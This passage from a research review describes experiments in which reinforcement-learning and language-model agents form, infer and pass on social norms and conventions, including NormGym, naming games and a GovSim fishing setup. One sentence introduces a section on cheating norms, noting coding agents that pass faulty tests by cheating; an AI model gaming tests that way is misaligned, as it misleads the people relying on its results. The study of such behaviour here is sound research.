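Different populations of these agents settled on different colours. At the start, the agents move and fire almost at random, so by chance those of one colour may get hit more often than others. The classifiers learn this slight pattern, and the bonus then encourages all the agents to repeat it, which makes it stronger and easier to learn. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

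Some populations even settled on blue, although half the agents would have earned more in an all-red field and the other half in an all-green one. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to treat planting blue as acceptable. The process therefore strengthens whatever norm gets started, good or bad. The researchers acknowledge that some games might lead these agents only to harmful or unfair norms.

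They also removed or changed parts of the design, using the pollution world and ten runs for each change.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Each classifier learns only from punishments its own agent observes | Rewards were lower than with public punishment but still above the baseline |
| α and β are equal | Rewards fell slightly but stayed above the baseline |
| The classifiers keep learning throughout training | Rewards rose sharply at first, then fell quickly |

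The last result matters most for whether the norm can sustain itself. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, well before the end of training. They suggest that a classifier that keeps learning may forget how to treat free-riders once free-riding has become rare. Similarly, in Axelrod's metanorms game, vengefulness could drift downwards once defections had become rare. Freezing the classifiers fixes each agent's idea of what the group disapproves of, although its behaviour can still change. The norms' lasting stability is therefore partly due to the researchers' intervention.

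They also built in the motive to punish in line with the group, the public record of punishments and the colours that show what agents have been doing. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it could not learn a norm against something that leaves no visible trace. But nobody told the agents which colour to plant or whom to punish, so the content of the norm came from the agents, unlike in the poison study.

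The results are also stronger evidence of a norm than a count of red berries would be, because the agents treat deviation differently from conformity and each has learned to predict disapproval. The classifier's prediction resembles a normative expectation, though it tracks what others punish, not what they think is right. Agents also fire for selfish reasons, such as driving a rival away from a berry, and early on the classifier may learn that pattern as if it were a norm.

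Puelma Touzel presents his traffic-light theory as a counterpart to these experiments. His model assumes agents already know which part of their surroundings to use as a signal, whereas the agents in the berry field had to discover from the pixels that colour mattered.

### Group bias without a rule

A later study, *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), shows how agents can develop what looks like a social rule when no rule exists. The researchers trained eight red and eight blue agents to collect coloured resources and then meet a partner. Partners got more reward the more similar their collections were, and the agents' own colours had no effect on reward. Each agent spent part of its training only with agents of its own colour and the rest in groups whose colour mix the researchers varied.

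When the researchers gave a copy of an agent a choice between a red and a blue partner, it tended to choose its own colour. This bias was largest in agents that never met the other colour during training. In agents that had any contact with the other colour, the bias declined as training went on. Agents that could see the other colour but were separated from it by a wall remained strongly biased. The bias disappeared when the layout of the world led agents to interact mostly with the other colour.

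Red agents chose red partners because they had more experience of being rewarded by their own colour. An observer who saw only these choices might suspect a norm against mixing, but the agents had no beam to punish those who mixed. The bias is a habit in the sense of the corridor example, even though a whole group shares it.

### From beams to messages

The beam in these worlds reduces its target's reward or stops the target from earning any. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction more broadly, as information that makes certain behaviour less likely in similar situations. On this account, a rebuke also influences those who witness it or hear about it later. The paper notes that standard reinforcement learning models cannot easily explain how agents learn from the punishment of others. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues could learn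 this way only because the researchers had given them a classifier for that purpose.

Recent work on punishment increasingly uses language-model agents, which can read and write such messages. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), competing agents can report one another's violations, and the penalty is removal from the platform. The agents no longer have to chase violators, but reporting is voluntary and they seldom do it, so many violations may go unpunished. The paper proposes small rewards for accurate reports, similar to the bonus for hitting a marked agent in the poison study.

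*Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 silly rules to test whether language models can learn a community's norms, because made-up rules are unlikely to appear in the models' training text.

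## Learning the unwritten rules of an existing group

The agents in the berry field started training together, so none of them had to learn rules that others already followed. An institution can outlast its members only if newcomers learn its rules. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's planned building, a new robot might have found unwritten traffic customs. It could have learned them by trial and error, with many collisions, or by watching the other robots and working out which rules would explain their behaviour.

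Researchers call this ability normative competence. *Normative Modules* (2024), which proposes a component for language-model agents that join an established group, defines it broadly. A competent agent can recognise a group's norms and institutions, complies when sanctioned, and has the ability and an incentive to punish others. Most experiments with newcomers have tested only whether they can work out a rule and obey it.

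### Inferring a rule from what others avoid

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave a newcomer a list of 68 candidate rules and had it update the probability of each one as it watched the other agents. The agents live in a grid world where they eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and a visible role, such as farmer or cleaner. Some candidate rules are prohibitions, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory". Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as "if you are a cleaner and more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, clean it within 20 steps".

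The newcomer assumes that the other agents plan ahead to get what they want, and that they all know the same rules and dislike breaking them. The second assumption may be false, since some of the others may be newcomers too, but it lets the newcomer combine evidence from all of them without working out what each one believes.

Suppose an agent next to an apple in someone else's territory can either take it or walk past. In the model, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition costs 1. The newcomer expects others to choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If we look only one step ahead and there is no rule, the probability of walking past is

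e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27.

If there is a rule, the downside of breaking it cancels out the value of the apple, so an agent walks past with probability 0.5, compared with 0.27 if there is no rule. By Bayes' rule, each time the newcomer sees an agent pass up such an apple, it multiplies its odds that the rule exists by 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86. Each time it sees an agent take one, it multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.73, or about 0.68.

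| What the newcomer has seen | Probability that the rule exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One agent walks past an apple | 8.9% |
| Five such cases | 54% |
| Ten such cases | 96.3% |
| Ten such cases, then one agent takes an apple | 94.7% |

The starting probability of 5 per cent comes from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan. Their newcomer obeys a rule once the rule's probability reaches 95 per cent, so in this simplified example it would start obeying after seeing ten missed opportunities and stop after seeing one theft. An agent that walks across an empty field provides no evidence here, because it would have done the same without the rule.

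In the full experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules, and it learned most of the rules within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that learners without a model of their world have needed millions of steps. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because this newcomer started with a good model of its world and a list of possible rules that included the right ones.

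The newcomer also learned rules that did not exist. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the five real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it adopted were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. The river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions and mistook this for deliberate avoidance. Because it judged each rule separately, evidence for one rule could make it adopt several similar ones.

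The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a rule that farmers must pay their cleaners. Farmers had to chase their cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the rule didn't exist. After 300 steps, it gave the rule an average probability of only 0.4.

### Passing rules on to the next generation

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether rules could survive when every agent eventually died. They used six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the rules at the start. When an agent died, it was replaced by a newcomer that assigned every rule a low probability.

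The prohibition against picking too many apples survived for three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But obligations disappeared even with lifetimes of 600 steps, though the newcomer in the first experiment had learned most of the rules in half that time.

One reason is that everyone obeys a general prohibition, so a newcomer can learn it from five other agents. Only cleaners have to clean the river, so a new cleaner has just one agent to learn from. The way these agents handled uncertainty probably made this worse. Every ten steps, they drew a new random set of rules to follow, including each rule with the probability they currently assigned to it, rather than waiting until they were 95 per cent sure. A cleaner might therefore drop the obligation on its way to the river, leaving its successor with nothing to observe.

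An institution's specialised duties may be harder to pass on than its general prohibitions, especially if few members perform them. For example, a robot that joined a warehouse as its only queue manager would have nobody to imitate.

### Norms that arise without punishment

In another experiment, three agents started with no experienced agents to learn from and no way to punish one another. Each initially gave every one of the 68 candidate rules a probability of 5 per cent and again drew a random set of rules to follow, this time every 15 steps. An agent would therefore start out following three or four rules on average.

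Suppose one agent happens to draw the rule against taking apples from others' territory. The other two see it walk past an apple and raise their probability for that rule, which makes them more likely to draw it themselves. If they do, they produce further evidence for it. In the simulations, the agents came to agree on a set of rules this way.

Many of these were silly rules, and one of the ten most common forbade moving while facing east. Because the agents disliked breaking any rule they believed in, they could maintain a useless rule as easily as a useful one. By contrast, groups that followed the five rules from the first experiment collected more reward and kept more of their orchards alive than groups without rules.

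The agents' expectations are self-confirming, as in Lewis's account of convention. But the researchers supplied the list of possible rules, the assumption that everyone shares the same rules, and the motive to obey. Chance and learning determined only which rules on that list the agents adopted.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan defend building in the motive to comply by arguing that designers can often give machines that motive. They accept that sanctions matter when designers can't control other agents' motives. An agent with no aversion to breaking rules could learn which apples the others leave alone and still eat them.

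### NormGym: a newcomer among strangers

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer only had to choose among listed rules. Language models can put a rule into words themselves, and Li and colleagues built *NormGym* to test how well they do this. It has 50 arbitrary norms in four families.

| Family | What the norms govern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave through the left door |
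| Procedure | How or when an agent may act | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | Where agents stand relative to others | The queue must bend to the left |
| Allocation | Who gets a shared resource | At most two agents may be in a marked zone |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café with other agents, trying to reach goals such as a seat and then an exit. The others all follow the hidden norm except one, which doesn't know the norm and whose violations the newcomer can learn from. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm. At each step, the newcomer states what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.

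The researchers then freeze this belief and test the newcomer in new situations, both in the café and in a layout it has not seen, such as a bank or library. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm and an agent can't succeed by ignoring it. Joint success requires completing both goals without any violations.

| Newcomer | Joint success, seen layout | Joint success, unseen layout | Goals completed, seen layout |
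|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Better of two reinforcement learners | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the rule, not following it. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, about four people per norm, and the researchers reported only the best result for each norm. The human figure is therefore evidence that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

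The reinforcement learners trained on each norm separately for a million steps. Without penalties, they completed nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the café tests they only waited. An agent lost 20 points for breaking the norm and earned 10 for reaching a goal, so standing still was a safe choice if it had not learned which moves were forbidden.

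### Learning from one's own mistakes but not from others'

The language models' stated beliefs improved mainly in the first 50 steps. A model's beliefs improved most after it broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

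In one run in *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Every breach of a rule in *NormGym* brings a penalty, so a single such move without one was enough to disprove the rule. Other agents made 173 of these moves without a penalty over the next 56 steps, but the model revised its belief only after it received a penalty itself.

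The set-up may explain part of this difference. The memory that the models carried from step to step recorded the sanctions they received, but apparently not those that others received. The researchers could test this by recording everyone's sanctions in the same way.

Like the Bayesian newcomer, the language models added rules that did not exist. For example, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends left, but added an exit route and areas to keep out of. Across all 50 norms, 43 per cent of the rules in its final beliefs were unsupported additions.

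Li and colleagues also tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its accuracy from 53 to 80 per cent, but its joint success in the full test stayed at zero. Training it both to judge moves and to choose permitted ones raised joint success to 13.7 per cent, the best result of the four kinds of training, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. Practice at applying norms did little to help this model discover them, though larger models might benefit more.

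### Telling a norm from a quirk

A newcomer that copies everything the others do might follow a norm without knowing which of its actions matter. Li and colleagues tested for this using eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. They gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, but did worse on the two that forbade using a door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way.

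*Reading the Room* found much more indiscriminate copying. In its experiments, a small language model joins a group that discusses difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer could not learn the norm from a memory of past discussions alone, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. It did better with an added component that inferred the norm or edited its messages to resemble the others'.

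The researchers then gave individual group members quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied more of the quirks. Paying attention to sanctions reduced the copying somewhat, but even components designed to compare accepted messages with rejected ones did not solve the problem.

Copying can be reasonable, because a newcomer can't be sure which customs matter. Children also copy unnecessary actions, apparently because they take them to be norms, but they do so less when copying has a drawback. To test whether the models would also copy less in that case, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers kept copying, and their accuracy and compliance fell steeply in nearly every version.

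The two studies used different models, which may explain much of the disagreement. The feedback also differed, since a red cross in *NormGym* appears immediately after a particular move, whereas "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a long message. The eight norms in the *NormGym* check may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because the model already handled them perfectly.

### Rewarding the norm as well as the task

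Designers could also identify a norm themselves and reward agents for following it. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50 points, but a collision leaves the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

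The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 games between people, and found three features of successful crossings:

- **The outcome becomes predictable early.** The researchers measured uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first or they collide. This is about 1.58 if all three are equally likely, but only 0.57 if one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each.
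- **The players make complementary choices.** One claims priority and the other yields.
- **The players respect an existing advantage.** The one that starts closer or faster tends to go first.

The third feature, like Gintis's property norm, gives both players a signal about who should yield. When copies of the same agent played each other, agents without this feature scored worse because neither copy had a reason to take a different role.

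They then trained two reinforcement learners that differed only in their rewards. The first had a reward based only on the task. The second had a norm-based reward, which added penalties when the outcome stayed uncertain and when both players pushed ahead or both held back. By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.15 for the first learner and 0.05 for the second. In a tournament among ten kinds of agent, the agent with the norm-based reward had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its partners. The agent trained on the task alone had a fairly good individual score but a notably lower combined score.

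Yang and colleagues conclude that optimising for the task is not enough to produce socially coordinated behaviour. However, their norm-based reward also gave twice as much weight to the risk of collision and included a bonus for raising both players' expected scores. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the norms themselves. A fairer comparison would give the task-only agent the same collision penalty and bonus.

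Imitation also did worse than the norm-based approach. Agents trained only on the most successful human games did worse than those trained on a wider range of games, probably because their training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

### Does inferring a rule amount to holding a norm?

A learner can infer a group's norms without adopting them. An anthropologist, for example, may describe a village's food taboos perfectly and still eat whatever she likes at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes an influential model by Sripada and Stich that separates inferring norms from adopting them. One mechanism notices signs of a norm and infers its content. A second stores the norm, recognises when it applies, and produces the motivation to obey it and to punish those who don't. *I Know I Should* makes a similar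 distinction between sensing the appropriate thing to do and caring enough to do it.

By this standard, each experiment covers only part of what it takes to hold a norm. The newcomer in *NormGym* infers a rule and has a reason to obey it, but it can only move or wait, so it cannot punish anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents infer rules and obey them without any threat, because the researchers designed them to treat breaking a rule as a loss. The agents in the pedestrian game do not have to infer the norm, because the researchers had already turned it into a reward.

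Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what kind of motivation a norm requires. On Sripada and Stich's account, people who have internalised a norm obey it for its own sake, although other motives can outweigh this one. On accounts like Bicchieri's, whether people obey depends on what they expect of others. A newcomer that obeys only to avoid a penalty meets neither standard, even if it can state the rule accurately. Some researchers think that certain norms exist only in patterns of interaction, without anyone representing them as rules. If so, an agent that can't state a rule correctly may still have the norm.

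Experimenters could test whether newcomers do more than infer a group's norms. After the learning period, they could tell a newcomer that sanctions had ended, while the other agents went on complying and disapproving of breaches, and see whether it still complied. They could also let it give up a little of its own reward to sanction others, and see whether it sanctioned those who broke the norm. Children already enforce norms at about two and a half years old.

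How long an institution lasts depends partly on whether newcomers learn to enforce its norms. If they obey only because older members punish them, and never learn to punish violations themselves, nobody will enforce the norm once the last older member leaves. An automatic penalty like the one in *NormGym* would hide this problem because it would continue after those members had left.

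## Conventions in populations of language models

The newcomers in *NormGym* joined groups whose rules the researchers had already written. In other experiments, language models start without a shared rule, and researchers test whether they can agree on one. Many of these experiments use the naming game, which people have also played in laboratories, so we can compare the models' results with theirs.

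### The naming game

In the naming game, a whole population has to settle on one name for something, although its members only ever meet in pairs. The version for language models works like this:

1. Chance picks two agents.
2. Each chooses a name from a list without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees what the other chose and adds the meeting to its memory, which holds only its last few meetings.

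Another pair is then chosen at random. This is like the corridor game with more than two sides to choose from. No agent sees the whole population, and none earns extra if everyone agrees.

Theorists often use a version without points, the minimal naming game. One agent says a name from its own list. If the listener has that name, both agents delete all names but that one from their lists. If not, the listener adds it.

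In 2015, Centola and Baronchelli had people play the naming game. A shared name emerged when anyone could meet anyone, but not when people could meet only their neighbours along a line or only four others in a random network, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). In 2018, Centola and other colleagues added a subgroup that always used a different name. This committed minority overturned the established name once it made up 21 to 25 per cent of the group, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026).

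### Twenty-four copies of a model

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population consisted of copies of one model, usually 24. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last five meetings. The prompt described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" but didn't mention a population or say that the partner would keep changing.

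Populations of agents settled on a shared letter with all four models. At first several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly took over. Populations using every model except Llama-2 reached agreement by population round 15, where one round is as many meetings as there are agents. In further tests with Llama-3, populations of up to 200 agents agreed after a similar number of rounds, and agents could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

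### How a group can prefer a letter that no agent prefers

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas equally good letters should win about equally often. Sometimes the agents already favored a letter before they interacted. When Llama-3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and their populations settled on A. List order can't explain this, because each agent saw the letters in a new random order at every meeting.

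But groups also developed preferences when single agents had none. In one test with only Q and M as options, a Llama-3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half, yet all 40 populations settled on M.

Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model responds to its first few meetings. After one meeting, it treats the two letters almost alike. It nearly always repeats a letter that matched and switches after a mismatch. The difference in how it treats the letters appears after two meetings.

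| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q | 55% |
| It chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | 85% |

The agents in the last two rows have had the same experience with the letters swapped, yet the second chooses M 85 per cent of the time, while the first chooses Q only 45 per cent of the time. The model is therefore biased towards M. Across the most common memories, the chance of choosing M at the third meeting is 56 per cent, so agents meet M more often, succeed with it more often and keep choosing it.

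The asymmetry was in the model from the start, but it affects only agents with certain memories, which they acquire by interacting. Testing one agent with an empty memory therefore misses it. The researchers also examined a version of Llama-3.1 without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. This version had no initial preference between two random strings but favoured one by the second meeting, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

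### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and made some agents always choose the other. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that converted everyone else.

| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
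| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Claude's figures are close to the human ones, but the other models' figures vary so much that language models have no single tipping point. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. Llama-3 populations always settled on M, yet an eighth of the agents could overturn it, so a letter that always wins is not necessarily hard to dislodge. The Llama-3 figures are less certain because they come from only three runs and from agents that remembered three meetings instead of five.

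Sen and Airiau's four fixed agents had an easier task, because the learners around them had not yet settled on anything.

### Why the size of the group matters

Running a language model for every choice takes too much computation in very large populations. To avoid this, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, limited the game to two words and a memory of five meetings, which leaves 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. Simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities, and their behaviour closely matched that of the actual models.

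The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words with social meanings. They found three ways a group's preference can differ from a single agent's. The examples below come from groups of 24 and apply to both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

| Word pair | A single agent's first choice | The group's choice |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leans towards "Mexican" | Favours "Mexican" more strongly |
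| White, African | No preference | Favours "African" |
| Straight, gay | Leans towards "straight" | Favours "gay" |

The minimal naming game can produce only the first effect, in which the group amplifies a preference its members already have. Which word a population favours also depends on the model. Single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" nearly the same way, but QwQ and Phi populations favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his". The words don't refer to anything in the game, so these results aren't evidence of what a model would write about actual people.

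Larger groups are more predictable. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9 per cent of the time with 3 agents, 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 1,000. The size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word a group favours. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

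In a small group, luck in the early choices can decide the outcome. If ten agents each choose between two words at random, at least seven will choose the same word about a third of the time. With 1,000 agents, a split that uneven almost never happens, so the model's small asymmetries have time to take effect.

Flint and colleagues described the limit of an infinitely large population with the equation

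dx<sub>k</sub>/dt = −x<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(i, j),

where x<sub>k</sub> is the share of agents with memory k, and P<sub>k</sub>(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory stops being k, and the double sum counts those whose memory becomes k.

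For most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word is stable. Agreement on the other word is either unstable, or stable but not something a large population can reach when it starts with empty memories. When Llama chooses between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large populations never settle.

### Is it still a convention if the outcome is fixed?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for a norm. Agents' behaviour must become more alike, their reactions to one another must sustain the pattern, and different groups in similar conditions must be able to settle on different patterns. The paper concludes that the letters in the original experiment pass, although only weakly on the third because some letters won so often. Flint's populations fail the third test once they are large enough for one word always to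 win. The same behaviour can therefore count as a norm in a group of 20 but not in one of 20,000.

Lewis's definition is more lenient because it requires only that an alternative would also work, not that a group could reach it by itself. Stable agreement on the less favoured word can therefore be a real alternative even if large populations never reach it.

Anagnou and Salge also object that the experimenters gave the models a motive to match by awarding points. In their view, these experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a motive to do so, but not which norms they would form from whatever motives they acquired in training.

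### Who meets whom

The human groups failed to agree when their networks were sparse, but simulated language models usually succeed. Passaro and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that used Flint's tables of probabilities. The agents took up to twelve times as long to agree when each had only four neighbours, but they failed to agree for only two of Llama's word pairs. They also failed with those pairs when large populations mixed freely, although a sparse network made agreement possible for one pair, "young" and "old". The simulations could run for 100,000 rounds, far longer than any laboratory session with people, which may explain much of the difference from the human groups.

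The network's structure also occasionally changed which convention won. GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" rather than "he" when any two agents could meet, but settled on "he" 95 per cent of the time when each agent had four neighbours.

The position of a committed minority matters even more. In a network where a few agents had many connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they were the best connected, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they were the worst connected.

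Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found less agreement. They ran 432 games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with three neighbours and ten letters to choose from. In networks with tight clusters, the population tended to settle into several local conventions. Longer memories made it settle sooner, but still without agreeing on a single convention. Their games had more options and lasted only about 100 rounds, so some of these populations might have agreed eventually.

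### Have the models read about this game?

Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections to the original experiment. The first is that an agent keeps the name that matched most recently, which makes further matches on that name more likely and the eventual agreement trivial. Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is standard in the naming game and explains only how a pair agrees. The agents in a successful pair next meet others that may have settled on a different name, and if every agent kept the first name that matched, the population would never agree.

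Barrie and Törnberg's second objection is that the models may be drawing on their training text. To support it, they showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each. Most models correctly answered that it was a coordination game and that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, because a model could still recognise the payoffs. This doubt is a problem for one of the original controls, in which agents chose between random six-character strings and still developed a shared preference.

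In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether the instructions described a single opponent or a whole population. Every answer was a single opponent, so the models did not seem to recognise the published experiments, most of which involve populations. Ashery and colleagues also argue that if the agents had been following a script, they would have kept the established letter when a committed minority challenged it, and Llama-3.1 populations would not have abandoned Q by themselves.

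The argument about minorities is weaker than it looks, because a model that knows how to coordinate with one partner also knows to switch when its partners keep choosing something else. Textbook knowledge could therefore produce the reversals. But it does not explain why M beats Q, or why "straight" wins in a group of five and "gay" in a group of six. The training-data objection is therefore strongest against the claim that models coordinate spontaneously, and much weaker against the findings about which convention wins.

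The models' answers also suggest that this convention doesn't meet Lewis's definition, which requires common knowledge within a population. The agents apparently don't know they are part of a population, and each has expectations only about a single imagined partner.

### A replication with twelve models

Bin Tareaf repeated the game with twelve smaller models that anyone can download. Ten of them formed conventions. In five, the agents matched in every one of the first twenty meetings he examined, always on the first name in the list, which suggested that they weren't negotiating.

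However, he had shown every agent the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, these five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree instead of 50, the earliest point at which his test could detect agreement. They still chose the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

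The models agreed at least twice as fast as agents in the minimal naming game, who took a median of 2,076 meetings. Bin Tareaf concludes that some real negotiation takes place but that a shared starting preference shortens it.

Convention formation was the most robust of his findings across five kinds of game, but small changes could prevent it. Phi-3 populations formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description in a table. Llama-3.1-8B populations never formed a convention until he gave the agents a self-interested character, after which they always did.

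He could estimate a tipping point for seven models. It was 20 per cent for two of them and 30 per cent or more for the other five. None of these estimates fell within the human range, but he tested only a few sizes of minority. In two other models, no minority he tested overturned the convention, and the largest was 40 per cent.

### Are copies of one model separate agents?

Twenty-four copies of a model may agree without interacting, because they are alike and each would have made the same choice anyway. Ashery and colleagues partly controlled for this by using pairs of names for which single agents had no preference. Two such agents match only half the time at their first meeting, so they need interaction to do better.

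Even then, the copies respond to their memories in the same way. In most simulations with simple learners, every agent also uses the same learning rule, so this alone doesn't make the agreement trivial. But 40 runs with one model are evidence about that model, not about language models in general.

Different models can also influence one another's conventions. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games that mixed models from seven families. The stronger model's convention took over, and within a family, stronger models had more influence. The paper attributes this to language models' tendency to choose whatever is most common in their memory, which larger models do more consistently. A large model therefore acts a little like a committed agent, because it is slower than smaller models to abandon the name it has been using.

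### Learning without changing the model

The Q-learners and neural networks of the earlier sections changed their policies as they learned, but a language model in the naming game keeps the same policy because its weights (the numbers set during training) aren't updated. Only the text in its memory changes. Flint's tables make this explicit, since each agent's response to a given memory stays the same throughout the game.

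This still counts as learning in the sense that experience changes what the agent does. In Young's adaptive play, agents likewise apply a fixed rule to a sample of past rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play, which responds to partners' past choices, described their agents' behaviour well. Suppose an agent chooses M and its partner chooses Y. If the agent learns only from its own rewards, it becomes less likely to choose M but has no reason to prefer Y to the other eight letters. If it predicts its partner's choices, it becomes more likely to choose Y.

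The main difference is how long the convention can last. If an experimenter cleared the agents' memories, the convention would disappear and the population might settle on another name. Even without a reset, five meetings replace everything an agent remembers. Trained networks store the convention in their weights, and it takes much longer to form. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 neural agents that learned to name things through an average of 100,000 interactions each, whereas the five fastest models in Bin Tareaf's shuffled games agreed after about 6 to 11 meetings per agent. The neural agents communicated successfully 96 to 99 per cent of the time and scored 91 to 92 per cent on a measure of how conventional their language was.

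## Norms of restraint and of cheating among language models

In the naming game, an agent gains by following the convention. Restraint is harder to sustain, because an agent that takes less than it could from a shared stock gives something up, and much of the benefit goes to others. Likewise, a coding agent that refuses to cheat may fail a faulty test that its teammates pass. Researchers have put language models in both situations.

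### Five fishers and one lake

A common-pool resource is a stock that many can draw on and that renews itself but collapses if overused. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test built around such resources. In its best-known setting, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below five tons. A run lasts at most 12 months.

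If each agent catches 10 tons, half the fish remain and grow back to 100 tons, so the agents can catch the same amount every month. The table shows what happens if each tries to catch 12 tons instead.

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

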